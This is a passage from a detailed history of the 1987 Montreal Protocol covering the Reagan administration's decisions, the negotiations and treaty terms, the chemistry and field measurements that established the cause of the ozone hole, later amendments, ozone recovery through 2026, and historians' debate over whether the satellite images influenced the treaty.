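Hodel became famous for a different proposal, that people wear hats and sunglasses. Benedick recalls opponents of the treaty claiming that cowboy hats and sunglasses could solve the problem, but he does not name Hodel. The environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News names him and describes explosions of laughter from environmentalists and Congress. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* recounts that in June the cartoonist Herblock drew the idea beside the advice "in case of nuclear war,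 just dig a hole".

The proposal was less foolish as a response to skin cancer than the jokes suggested. The Cabinet's background paper noted that changes in people's habits had increased skin cancer, so other changes could reduce it. The economists had already prepared an answer for the meeting on 20 May, which was that people greatly value being able to go outside without covering up, so giving that up is also a loss. Hats would also do nothing for crops or for the small organisms at the base of marine food chains.

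In early June, by contrast, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong agreement, according to Benedick's *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), a briefing for the Deputy Secretary of State. The resolution urged an automatic 50% cut in production. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Meese that reversing the American position could reopen the whole negotiation. Meese answered that the President should hear from every interested member of the Cabinet.

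Reagan met the Council on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. Six days later he initialled his choices on an options memorandum from the Domestic Policy Council. The second-phase cut had divided his advisers most:

| Option for the further 30% cut | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Automatic, unless two-thirds of members vote to reverse it | EPA and State |
| Only if a majority votes for it after a scientific review | Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, the Council on Environmental Quality and the Trade Representative |
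| No further cut scheduled for now | Commerce, Interior and the White House science office |

Reagan chose the automatic cut, which had the fewest supporters, and also sided with the State Department on every other disputed issue. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a history based on the declassified papers, states that he rejected every option the Interior Department supported. This is slightly overstated, because Interior and State both favoured trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty, and Reagan approved them.

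Nobody has found a record of why Reagan decided as he did. Benedick gave most of the credit to Shultz, his own superior. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, argues that economic arguments played a significant role, but he was a White House staff economist at the time. The National Security Archive adds that the Iran-Contra hearings had weakened the administration's conservatives that month. It also notes that Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, and that some scholars have wondered whether this influenced him.

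The legal position probably mattered at least as much as any of these. The memorandum warned Reagan that if the talks failed, Congress and the courts might force the United States to cut CFCs alone. Hodel's side could offer him a weaker treaty but could not promise that American companies would escape regulation. Benedick also remembers industry staying conspicuously out of the campaign against the treaty.

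### What moved the other governments

In July the State Department found that the other governments still disagreed. Canada, Norway and New Zealand openly supported the American position, and Belgium and Denmark supported it privately. The European Commission was resisting large cuts, which encouraged Japan and the Soviet Union to resist them too. An agreement with the EC was therefore likely to bring the others closer to the American position.

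The main obstacle was disagreement over whether to limit production or consumption of CFCs. The EC wanted to limit only production. Reinstein told ADST that Europe exported about 40% of the CFCs it made. Under a 40% cut in production, European factories could therefore stop exporting and still supply European users with about as much as before, while countries that relied on imports from Europe went short. The United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and most other delegations agreed.

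Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner and beer. The treaty would limit both production and consumption, but it would let companies concentrate production in fewer plants, even across borders, because a chemical plant is inefficient when it runs far below capacity. Both men had instructions to hold out for their own side's formula, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose the compromise and then pretended to find it an interesting new idea. The EC accepted it fairly easily, but Reinstein had to override the EPA's objections during the final session in Montreal.

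The compromise avoided a consumption-only rule, which would have hurt Europe's manufacturers, and a production-only rule, which would have hurt their customers abroad. Trade restrictions gave reluctant governments another reason to join. The US Congress had drafted measures against countries that refused to share the burden, and the treaty would bar members from importing CFCs from non-members. IISD credits American pressure with bringing Japan and the European Commission to agreement.

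By June, Japan had also followed the EC in agreeing to include CFC-113 on the list of chemicals, according to the State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*. The Soviet Union was particularly worried about halons, which it used to protect military aircraft from fire. The Pentagon had the same concern, so the two governments shared an interest in freezing halons without cutting them, which is what the treaty did.

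Negotiators let developing countries with low consumption wait ten years before applying the controls. A country that refused to join would lose access to markets in the countries that did. Reinstein gave the example of a small Korean refrigerator. CFC substitutes were more expensive and insulated slightly less well, so a manufacturer still using CFCs could undercut American competitors unless importing countries kept its products out.

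### The terms of September 1987

The final treaty's timetable was close to the one in the chairman's text. The table compares both with a strategy paper that the US National Security Council prepared for the April session. "Entry" means the date the treaty came into force.

| Step, from 1986 levels | American strategy, April 1987 | Chairman's text, 30 April 1987 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
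| Freeze | Up to 2 years after entry | Within 2 years of entry | July 1989 |
| 20% cut | 2–4 years after entry | Within 4 years of entry | By 1994 |
| 50% cut | "Up to" 50%, 8–10 years after entry, subject to science | 6 or 8 years after entry, depending on the voting rule | By 1999 |
| 95% cut | "Up to" 95%, 14–16 years after entry, subject to science | Left to later decisions | Left to later decisions |

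The dates in the last column come from the State Department's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable to all American embassies. The United States gave up its scheduled 95% cut but obtained a firm 50% cut, which it had earlier described only as an upper limit. Because the cuts had calendar dates, slow ratification could not push them back.

The cuts applied to five chemicals together: CFC-11, 12, 113, 114 and 115. A tonne of one does not destroy as much ozone as a tonne of another, so the treaty gives each a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, with CFC-11 set at 1.0. Consider a country that consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8, in 1986:

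- 1986 level, and the limit under the freeze: (10,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) = 14,000 weighted tonnes
- Limit after the 20% cut: 14,000 × 0.8 = 11,200 weighted tonnes
- Limit after the 50% cut: 14,000 × 0.5 = 7,000 weighted tonnes

(The 0.8 in the second line is the share that remains after a 20% cut and has nothing to do with the weight of CFC-113.)

The country can choose how to reach 7,000. It could halve its use of both chemicals, or keep all its CFC-113, which counts as 4,000, and reduce CFC-11 to 3,000 tonnes. This flexibility made the treaty easier to accept for governments that could not yet replace a particular use. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department had wanted to exempt CFC-113 from the 20% cut because it had defence uses without a substitute. A weighted total let a country protect those uses without a formal exemption, provided it cut more elsewhere.

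The protocol set a separate limit for halons, a freeze with no scheduled cuts. Halons deplete much more ozone per tonne than CFCs. In the Cabinet paper's table of American use in 1985, firefighting, which used halons, made up less than 3% of the tonnage but 20% of the ozone-depleting potential. Leaving halons out of the cuts was therefore a larger concession than it would appear from tonnage alone.

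The ten-year grace period covered developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person. This limit was almost twice the world average that Canada had cited in Geneva, and it left those countries considerable room to increase their use. The Cabinet paper had warned in May that the concessions then under discussion could double the world's production ceiling if countries used them fully. The limit reduced that risk, because a country that exceeded it would lose the rest of its grace period.

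The treaty set three levels of restriction on trade with countries outside it. Members would ban imports of the chemicals themselves, and later of listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They agreed only to study whether it was feasible to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, mainly electronics. A country outside the treaty would be exempt from the restrictions if it could show that it was taking equivalent action. Reinstein recalls that Colombia was the only country this applied to.

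The treaty would come into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In June, Reagan had approved letting the American delegation judge when enough countries had joined. The fixed threshold was closer to what Interior and Commerce had wanted.

The protocol required its members to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with a new scientific assessment before each review. Members could then add chemicals or deepen the cuts. The reviews helped governments that disagreed about the evidence to sign the same text, because those that expected stronger evidence of harm could seek tighter limits later, and those that doubted the science could argue for relaxing them.

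### How many countries signed

Accounts of how many countries signed the protocol range from about two dozen to 46. The cable lists 24 that signed in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and the European Economic Community also signed, for a total of 25 signatures. The cable includes a request for UNEP to confirm the list because of some confusion about Denmark. InforMEA, the United Nations portal for environmental treaties, confirms the total, with 25 signatures dated that day.

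Another 21 countries signed between 29 October 1987 and 15 September 1988, bringing the total to 46 signatories. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) refers to 45 signatory nations, which is the total without the Community. Reagan's diary entry of 18 September 1987 mentions an agreement with 23 nations, the original 24 without the United States.

Another 31 countries took part in the Montreal conference but did not sign that day, among them the Soviet Union, China, Brazil, Australia and South Korea. Six more sent observers. Eight of the 24 signatories were developing countries: Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Panama, Senegal, Togo and Venezuela. Reinstein remembered the developing countries as basically absent and the Koreans as not having come to Montreal, but the cable, which was written a month after the conference and lists South Korea as a participant, is better evidence. His memory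 is more accurate for the largest potential users of CFCs. China took part but did not sign, India sent an observer who did not speak, and Pakistan had stayed out of the negotiations.

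## How the cause was proved and the treaty tightened

The governments that signed in Montreal agreed to limit CFCs before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Proving the link took until March 1988 and required measuring several gases besides ozone. By the end of 1992, the treaty's members had replaced the 50% cut due in 1999 with a complete phase-out due in 1996.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

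In 1986 atmospheric scientists were arguing over three explanations for the ozone hole. Some held that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone. Others proposed that the ozone was only being displaced, because Antarctic air warmed and rose when the Sun returned in spring, and ozone-poor air from below replaced the ozone-rich air. A third group suggested that the peak in solar activity around 1980 might have produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank during the polar winter and attacked ozone.

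The three explanations implied different amounts of other gases, which the ozone maps did not show. Nitrous oxide was especially useful for tracing air movements. Soils and oceans release it, and sunlight destroys it high in the stratosphere, so air that has recently risen contains much more of it than air that has sunk.

| | Chlorine monoxide | Nitrogen dioxide | Nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
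| Expected if chlorine was the cause | Very high | Low | No increase |
| Expected if rising air was the cause | Normal | Normal | High |
| Expected if the solar cycle was the cause | Normal | High | No increase |
| Measured in 1986 and 1987 | Very high | Very low | Low |

The solar explanation also implied that most of the loss should be high up, near the source of the nitrogen oxides. Under that explanation, ozone should have recovered as solar activity declined in the mid-1980s, but it kept falling.

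### Chemistry on polar clouds

The chemical explanation was also incomplete. The chlorine cycle proposed in 1974 works poorly in the lower stratosphere, where free oxygen atoms are scarce and most chlorine is in the inactive compounds hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). A full explanation had to show how the chlorine was released from these compounds and how it then destroyed ozone without free oxygen atoms.

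In 1986 Susan Solomon of NOAA and colleagues, including Sherwood Rowland, proposed that polar stratospheric clouds release it. The two compounds hardly react with each other as gases, but they do on the surface of a cloud particle:

- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particle. This reaction needs no light, so it can go on through the polar night. Even weak sunlight then splits the chlorine gas:

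- Cl₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl

Nitrogen dioxide normally stops the ozone destruction by combining with chlorine monoxide (ClO) to re-form chlorine nitrate. Over Antarctica, the clouds hold much of the nitrogen as nitric acid, and the larger particles carry it out of the stratosphere as they fall, so little nitrogen dioxide remains to recapture the chlorine. Earlier models had mostly left out reactions on particles.

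Solomon's group suggested a cycle that destroyed ozone by way of hypochlorous acid (HOCl). A different cycle turned out to matter more. Luisa and Mario Molina worked it out in the laboratory and published it in 1987:

- 2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)
- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
- Net effect: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

This cycle does not involve free oxygen atoms. Michael McElroy and colleagues had proposed a similar cycle in which chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide, so the bromine in halons also contributes to the hole.

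The cycle destroys ozone at a rate that depends on the square of the chlorine monoxide concentration, because two molecules of chlorine monoxide have to meet. Doubling the concentration makes the cycle four times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it 10,000 times as fast. This helps to explain why ozone fell so abruptly while chlorine rose fairly steadily. Experimenters could test the explanation by measuring chlorine monoxide, since the cycle could produce the hole only if the gas was far more abundant than anyone had measured at that height.

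### McMurdo, 1986

Solomon led the National Ozone Expedition, which reached McMurdo Station, the American base at 78° south, in late August 1986. The chemical industry helped pay for the expedition. Benedick recalls that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had also provided money when the British government stopped financing its scientists' Antarctic ozone work in 1985. The association opposed controls on CFCs, but it wanted to know whether they were damaging the ozone layer so that its members could plan.

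Four research groups worked side by side at McMurdo, each with a different method:

- NOAA's group analysed visible light from the sky and the Moon for nitrogen dioxide and chlorine dioxide (OClO). Chlorine dioxide forms when chlorine monoxide meets bromine monoxide, and sunlight soon breaks it up, so moonlight was useful for finding it.
- A group from the State University of New York at Stony Brook recorded the faint microwaves that chlorine monoxide emits. The shape of the signal depends on air pressure, which gave a rough idea of the gas's height.
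- A group from the University of Wyoming launched more than thirty balloons carrying ozone sensors.
- A group from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California used infrared sunlight to measure hydrogen chloride, chlorine nitrate, nitric acid and nitrous oxide.

Balloon measurements showed that nearly all the loss was between about 12 and 20 km, far below the 40 km at which modellers had expected chlorine to cause the first clear damage. Nitrogen dioxide was very low, whereas the solar explanation required it to be high. Nitrous oxide measurements did not support the idea that air was rising. Chlorine monoxide in the lower stratosphere was roughly a hundred times its usual level.

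On 20 October the team told reporters by telephone from McMurdo that it believed a chemical process was responsible. The announcement probably explains the cluster of American and French television reports that week. Scientists who favoured air movements as the explanation reasonably objected that nobody had reviewed the data. The instruments took measurements from a single place on the ground, and most of them measured the total amount of a gas overhead, so they couldn't show that the air with the most chlorine monoxide was also the air that was losing ozone.

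### The flights from Punta Arenas, 1987

To show that, someone had to measure both gases in the same air. In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners based two aircraft at Punta Arenas in southern Chile, with about 150 scientists and support staff. A converted DC-8 airliner made long flights across Antarctica at about 12 km, below most of the ozone loss. The ER-2, a single-seat research version of the U-2 spy plane, cruised at about 18 km and flew 12 missions into the polar vortex, reaching about 72° south. It carried separate instruments for ozone and chlorine monoxide. James Anderson's group at Harvard University had built the chlorine monoxide instrument within months.

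On the flights in late August, chlorine monoxide rose steeply as the aircraft crossed into the vortex, but ozone did not fall to match until mid-September. On 16 September, within a few degrees of latitude, chlorine monoxide climbed to about one part per billion, several hundred times the normal amount at that height, and ozone dropped by more than half. The two curves were close to mirror images, and even a brief rise in one gas coincided with a brief dip in the other.

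The plot alone could not have disproved the other theories, though NASA credits that day's data with doing so. Air inside the vortex differs from air outside in many ways, so chlorine monoxide could have been high there for reasons unrelated to the low ozone. The August flights made this much less likely, because the same instruments had crossed the same boundary a few weeks earlier, when chlorine monoxide was already high but most of the ozone was still there. The ozone loss therefore followed the rise in chlorine monoxide and occurred in the same air. The aircraft also found little nitrous oxide inside the vortex, so the air there had sunk during the winter rather than risen from below.

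The speed of the loss provided a further check. Ozone at the ER-2's altitude fell by more than half in about a month, which works out at a little over 2% a day:

0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

Chemists used reaction rates from the laboratory to calculate how fast the measured chlorine monoxide should destroy ozone. The result roughly matched the observed loss, though the reaction rates were still uncertain. Weather remained part of the explanation because it set the conditions for the chemistry.

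The decisive flight took place on the day governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. According to NASA, Susan Strahan, who analysed the chemical data, was in Punta Arenas with her colleagues while the delegates met in Montreal. The team announced its preliminary findings two weeks later, on 30 September, and later published the data in scientific journals. The plot that convinced most scientists therefore cannot have persuaded the delegates to sign.

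### The Ozone Trends Panel, March 1988

The flights settled the cause of the Antarctic loss but not whether ozone was falling elsewhere. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter in an Oxford University Press history, describes two disturbing claims from 1985, one of extreme seasonal loss in Antarctica and one of a large loss worldwide. The worldwide claim came from Donald Heath's analysis of Nimbus-7 data, but the ground stations did not show a decline that large.

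NASA organised the Ozone Trends Panel to resolve the conflict. Robert Watson of NASA chaired it, and more than 100 scientists took part. They compared satellite and ground records, both of which were imperfect. TOMS and its companion instrument, SBUV, measured ozone by comparing the light coming back from the Earth with sunlight reflected off a metal plate on the satellite. The plate darkened in space, and by different amounts at different wavelengths, so the calculated ozone values drifted downwards. The ground instruments didn't share a common drift, but individual stations had sudden jumps in their data after a repair or recalibration.

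Satellite and station errors are easy to tell apart. If the satellite's readings gradually fell below those of all the many stations it passed over, the error was in the satellite. A sudden jump at one station relative to the satellite, with no jump at its neighbours, meant the error was at that station. The panel used the ground stations to correct the satellite's drift, and researchers used the satellite to find stations whose records needed attention.

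The correction removed about half of the apparent worldwide loss. The drift of TOMS had totaled nearly 3 percentage points from late 1978 to late 1985. The remaining loss was about 2.5%, some of which the declining solar cycle could explain. The drift was too small to cast doubt on the hole.

The panel also found an ozone loss over populated regions that earlier studies of the ground data had missed. Those studies had mostly looked for a single year-round trend, but Rowland and his student Neil Harris analysed each month separately and found that the decline was largest in winter. The panel studied the band between 30° and 64° north, which includes most of the United States and Europe. After allowing for natural cycles, it estimated that ozone there fell by 1.7% to 3.0% for the year as a whole between 1969 and 1986, and by 2.3% to 6.2% in winter. Models had predicted a loss of about 1% a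 decade, or 1.7% over those 17 years, so the annual figures were at or above the forecast and the winter figures were mostly well above it.

On 15 March 1988 the panel announced that the evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic loss. It thought the northern loss might be wholly or partly due to CFCs and other trace gases. Benedick dates the proof of CFC involvement to this month, while NASA dates it to the flights of the previous September. The measurements were six months old by March, but the panel gave governments and companies a joint verdict on all the evidence.

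### DuPont gives up CFCs

Three US senators had asked DuPont to keep its 1970s promise to give up CFCs if science showed that they endangered health. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, writing that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, DuPont said it would stop producing CFCs, but it gave itself until about the end of the century to move its customers to substitutes.

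The short interval is good evidence that the panel's findings triggered the decision. One of DuPont's own scientists, Mack McFarland, had worked on the review, so the company could hardly dismiss it as the work of opponents. But the treaty had already made the promise much cheaper to keep. It would halve the CFC market by 1999, raise prices and create demand for substitutes that DuPont was better placed than most competitors to supply. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), Solomon says that CFCs were only 2% of DuPont's business even at their height, and that chemical companies could expect to make whatever replaced them. A company that depended on CFCs might have responded to the same report by asking for more research.

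### London and Copenhagen

Knowing the cause also changed what counted as an adequate treaty. The hole had appeared when chlorine in the stratosphere passed about 2 parts per billion. By the late 1980s the level was about 3, so a treaty that only held it there would have made the hole permanent.

The limits of 1987 would not have achieved even that, because CFCs leave the air so slowly. Suppose the atmosphere holds 20 years' worth of emissions of a gas that lasts 100 years. Natural processes then remove about a hundredth of the stock each year:

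- Annual removal = 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 of one year's emissions
- Cut needed to stop the gas increasing = 1 − 0.2 = 80%

These round numbers are close to the real ones for CFC-12 at the time. A 50% cut would have slowed the increase without ending it.

In Helsinki in May 1989, about 80 governments declared that they would phase out CFCs by 2000. The treaty's members made this binding in London in June 1990 and brought the dates forward in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table gives the limits for developed countries, leaving aside exemptions for essential uses.

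| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 50% cut by 1999 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | None | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| HCFCs | None | Reporting only | Phase-out by 2030 |
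| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | None | None | Freeze from 1995 |

Members could move this fast because the Protocol lets them tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by vote. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds all members without another round of ratification. Governments that accepted a mild limit on CFCs in 1987 therefore also accepted a procedure for making it severe. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Benedick counts over 90 controlled substances by 2001, up from the original eight.

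In London, members also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $240 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. The fund addressed the objection that countries with little responsibility for the damage would have to buy more expensive chemicals from those that had caused it. It still operates. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, slightly more than half of it in new contributions.

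### The ozone layer in 2026

The Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%, but the chemicals already in the air are disappearing much more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* states that their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third relative to levels before the hole since peaking around 2000.

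The 2025 and 2026 holes were very different, although the amount of chlorine can't have changed much between them. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 by ozone mass deficit, the mass of ozone needed to bring the whole area back up to 220 DU. The deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, 27% below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. The 2026 hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, about 90% of the record set in 2000, and NOAA measured a low of 105 DU over the South Pole. The Ozone Secretariat notes that the 2026 hole was large in area but less severe than those of the early 2000s.

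Paul Newman told NOAA that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years, which he takes as a sign of healing. The 2025 season doesn't fit that pattern well, since WMO found that depletion began relatively early, in late August. But both the early start and the small size of the 2025 hole are weak evidence about the trend, because they come from a single season.

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of recovery that depend less on the weather. Strahan and Anne Douglass used satellite measurements of hydrogen chloride, the compound that most of the chlorine forms after destroying the ozone around it. In 2018 they showed that chlorine over Antarctica was falling and ozone destruction was falling along with it.

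In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues tested what had caused the recovery. They used climate models to calculate the pattern of ozone change, by month and height, that falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals should produce, and compared it with satellite measurements since 2005. They also ran simulations to see how often natural variability alone would produce a similar pattern. The match was close enough for them to attribute the recovery to the reduction in these chemicals with 95% confidence. A run of warm springs could also raise total ozone, but probably not in the months and at the heights that the models predicted.

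Total ozone alone gives a less encouraging result. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Antarctic ozone trends from 1979 to 2023*, found that September ozone fell by about 6 DU a year before 2000 and rose by 1.5 DU a year from 2001 to 2019. With the period extended to 2023, the September trend was close to zero and the trend for the whole year was slightly negative. The four added years erased the upward trend because large holes came at the end of the series, where they have the most influence on a fitted line. He, Chang and colleagues link the low values of 2021 and 2022 to cold and to unusual behaviour in the circulation that carries ozone to the poles. Their result does not contradict the fingerprint study, because chlorine can be doing less damage even while the weather hides the improvement in total ozone.

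The 2022 international assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of this year. Strahan expects the holes to be smaller by about 2040, even in cold years.

The treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, although Solomon said in 2023 that nobody was making CFCs any more. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes into the air, compared with the 0.5% that negotiators had assumed. The study estimates that this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about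 seven years, to 2073. It must define recovery differently from the 2022 assessment, which gave a date of 2040, because a seven-year delay from then would end in 2047.

Illegal production has also occurred. In 2018 scientists at NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Many parts of the world have no stations close enough to locate a source. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed building more stations, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for the host countries.

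## Whether the images changed the treaty

People who helped make the Montreal Protocol say they deliberately left the ozone hole out of their arguments. Some historians reply that the hole influenced them anyway, and give NASA's maps much of the credit. This dispute confuses the effect of the discovery with the effect of the maps. A government could have learned of the ozone loss from a table of October averages, so the discovery could have changed the treaty without the maps. Most of the testimony is about the discovery rather than the maps.

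### Why negotiators set the hole aside

Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate in 2005 that during the talks most scientists had considered the hole an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had a cause other than human activity. The case for controls therefore rested on theory. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and at existing emission levels the models predicted no global depletion for at least another twenty years. The few ground-level measurements of UV-B even showed a decrease. Benedick insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents could not use an overstatement against it.

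Robert Watson of NASA, who led the international ozone assessments, said in a mid-1990s interview with the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, published by Klimazwiebel (2015), that he had thought the protocol necessary even if the hole was natural. He worried that if governments justified the treaty by the hole and research then showed that CFCs had not caused it, the argument would "backfire completely". He advised the Americans to argue their case as if there were no hole. He said the discovery was, on paper, irrelevant to the US government, which had already decided to push for a freeze and a 50% cut.

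The records don't support that last point if "already" means before the discovery. In 1984 the United States and its allies were proposing limits on spray cans, and the United States didn't propose cuts of up to 95% until late 1986.

Bhartia and McPeters write that the ozone hole arguably did not directly influence the signing of the Montreal Protocol, but they have no doubt that its discovery made the public and policymakers more willing to accept the phase-out of CFCs. They work at the NASA centre that made the maps, so they had reason to claim more credit, though they were not negotiators.

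This testimony is good evidence that the hole was not part of the formal case, but much weaker evidence that it had no influence. Watson would have had no reason to give his advice if he had expected governments to ignore the hole. Benedick's version also makes the treaty a triumph of foresight, which suits its chief American negotiator. But he was already presenting it that way in January 1988, before the Ozone Trends Panel reported, in a *Washington Post* article on the treaty titled "Acting Before the Disaster".

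### The case for the images

The political scientist Karen Litfin argues that the hole made precaution persuasive. Her *Ozone discourses* (1994) gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", who interpret research for policymakers. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, a review on the India Environment Portal, she thinks framing and interpretation matter as much as the findings. On this view, the hole was useful even without an agreed cause, because it showed that the atmosphere could change suddenly in a way no model had predicted. That made uncertainty a reason to act rather than wait.

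Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, agrees that the hole influenced the talks, although it was officially not a topic in Montreal. He quotes Sherwood Rowland, who told the *New York Times* in December 1986, just after the first negotiating session, that the loss had turned a computer hypothesis into "a current reality". This overstated the science, because the hypothesis had predicted a slow worldwide decline, not a collapse over Antarctica. It was still politically effective, because industry had always objected to regulation based on "pure theory" and there was now a large measured loss.

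Sebastian Grevsmühl and Régis Briday make a claim about the pictures themselves. In *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* they accept that negotiators said they had ignored the hole, but argue that the maps still played a significant part among experts, among diplomats and with the public. They draw on several kinds of source:

- oral-history interviews with Watson, with Joe Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and with Mack McFarland, DuPont's ozone scientist
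- a declassified document from the National Security Archive
- television programmes from French, Swiss and American broadcasters
- the press between May 1985 and mid-September 1987
- series of maps that scientific journals published in 1986 and 1987

Farman, for example, described in several interviews a meeting at a US embassy with Watson and the British atmospheric scientist Adrian Tuck.

These sources show that experts, officials and television viewers in several countries could see the maps before the treaty, but it is harder to establish whether the maps changed any government's position. The best evidence again comes from Watson, who told Grundmann that he had shown politicians in the European Community (EC) the satellite images together with the ground measurements, and that they had an effect. He believed that the hole was very important for the Europeans, though he called this "a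 very personal deduction". He had given the briefings himself, so he was not an independent judge of their effect. A change in a delegation's instructions soon after a briefing would be much stronger evidence.

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal issue that contains Grevsmühl and Briday's article, Turchetti and Adamson (2023) summarise the article's argument in two ways. They write that the maps were not a feature of the negotiations but heightened the negotiators' sense of urgency, which is plausible. They also write that imaging the hole did more to bring about remedies than discovering it did. This is difficult to defend because the maps were part of the discovery. They gave the public its first evidence that the loss covered an area the size of a continent, so a politician who found them alarming may have been reacting to the size of the hole rather than to the design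 of the maps.

### Explanations that do not need pictures

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) credits a network of experts. He relies on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, which took place much closer to the events than Benedick's testimony or Watson's interview. He calls the network an "epistemic community", meaning specialists who share beliefs about cause and effect and want similar policies. Its members gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and sometimes controlled the channels through which officials made decisions. By influencing the United States and DuPont, they changed the situation that every other government and company faced.

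Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to scientific assessment and bargaining. Watson's interview helps to explain why assessment mattered. Around 1980 he counted at least six or seven reports on ozone within about two years, and industry could dwell on the differences between them. He worked to replace them with a single international report. Tuck, who then worked for the British government, could not join a NASA project but could join one run by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), so Watson brought in the WMO for a 1981 report. Work on a larger assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, began in 1984, before the British paper on the hole. Its sponsors included UNEP and the German and British governments, and it involved about 150 scientists and ran to nearly 1,100 pages. With a common description of the risk, delegates could spend their time negotiating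 dates and percentages.

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, objects that perhaps the most important assessment, by the Ozone Trends Panel, came out the year after the treaty. This is a good argument against crediting the panel with the 1987 agreement, but the 1985 assessment was available in time.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Scott Barrett explain the treaty by national costs and benefits. White House economists expected the United States to gain about a hundred times what it would spend on a freeze and a 20% cut, so self-interest was reason enough to act. Their calculation used the slow global ozone loss predicted by models and did not depend on the hole. Grundmann adds a commercial motive. American CFC producers complained that the spray-can ban had given their European competitors an unfair advantage, and a treaty would put them all under the same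 rules. Lee Thomas, then head of the EPA, told TIME that Reagan was supportive, especially once it was clear that business was in favour and there was a market for alternatives.

### Testing the accounts against the dates

Each account implies a different pattern of events.

| Account | Pattern to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Negotiators set the hole aside (Benedick, Watson) | Similar demands before and after the maps appeared, and arguments that do not mention the hole |
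| The images mattered (Grevsmühl and Briday) | Demands that change after November 1985, soonest where coverage was heaviest |
| A network of experts (Haas) | Early changes in the governments and companies closest to the scientists |
| Assessment and bargaining (Parson) | Changes after assessments and workshops, and terms that follow the forecasts |
| Costs and benefits (Sunstein, Barrett) | Leadership by countries with much to gain or little to lose, whatever their newspapers printed |

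Governments were already working towards a protocol when the *New York Times* printed the map in November 1985. The Toronto Group had formed in 1983. Two months before the British paper appeared, the Vienna conference had empowered UNEP to begin protocol talks, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Grundmann notes that the conference also urged countries to control their CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable". *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with compelling the US EPA to adopt an action plan long before the science was certain.

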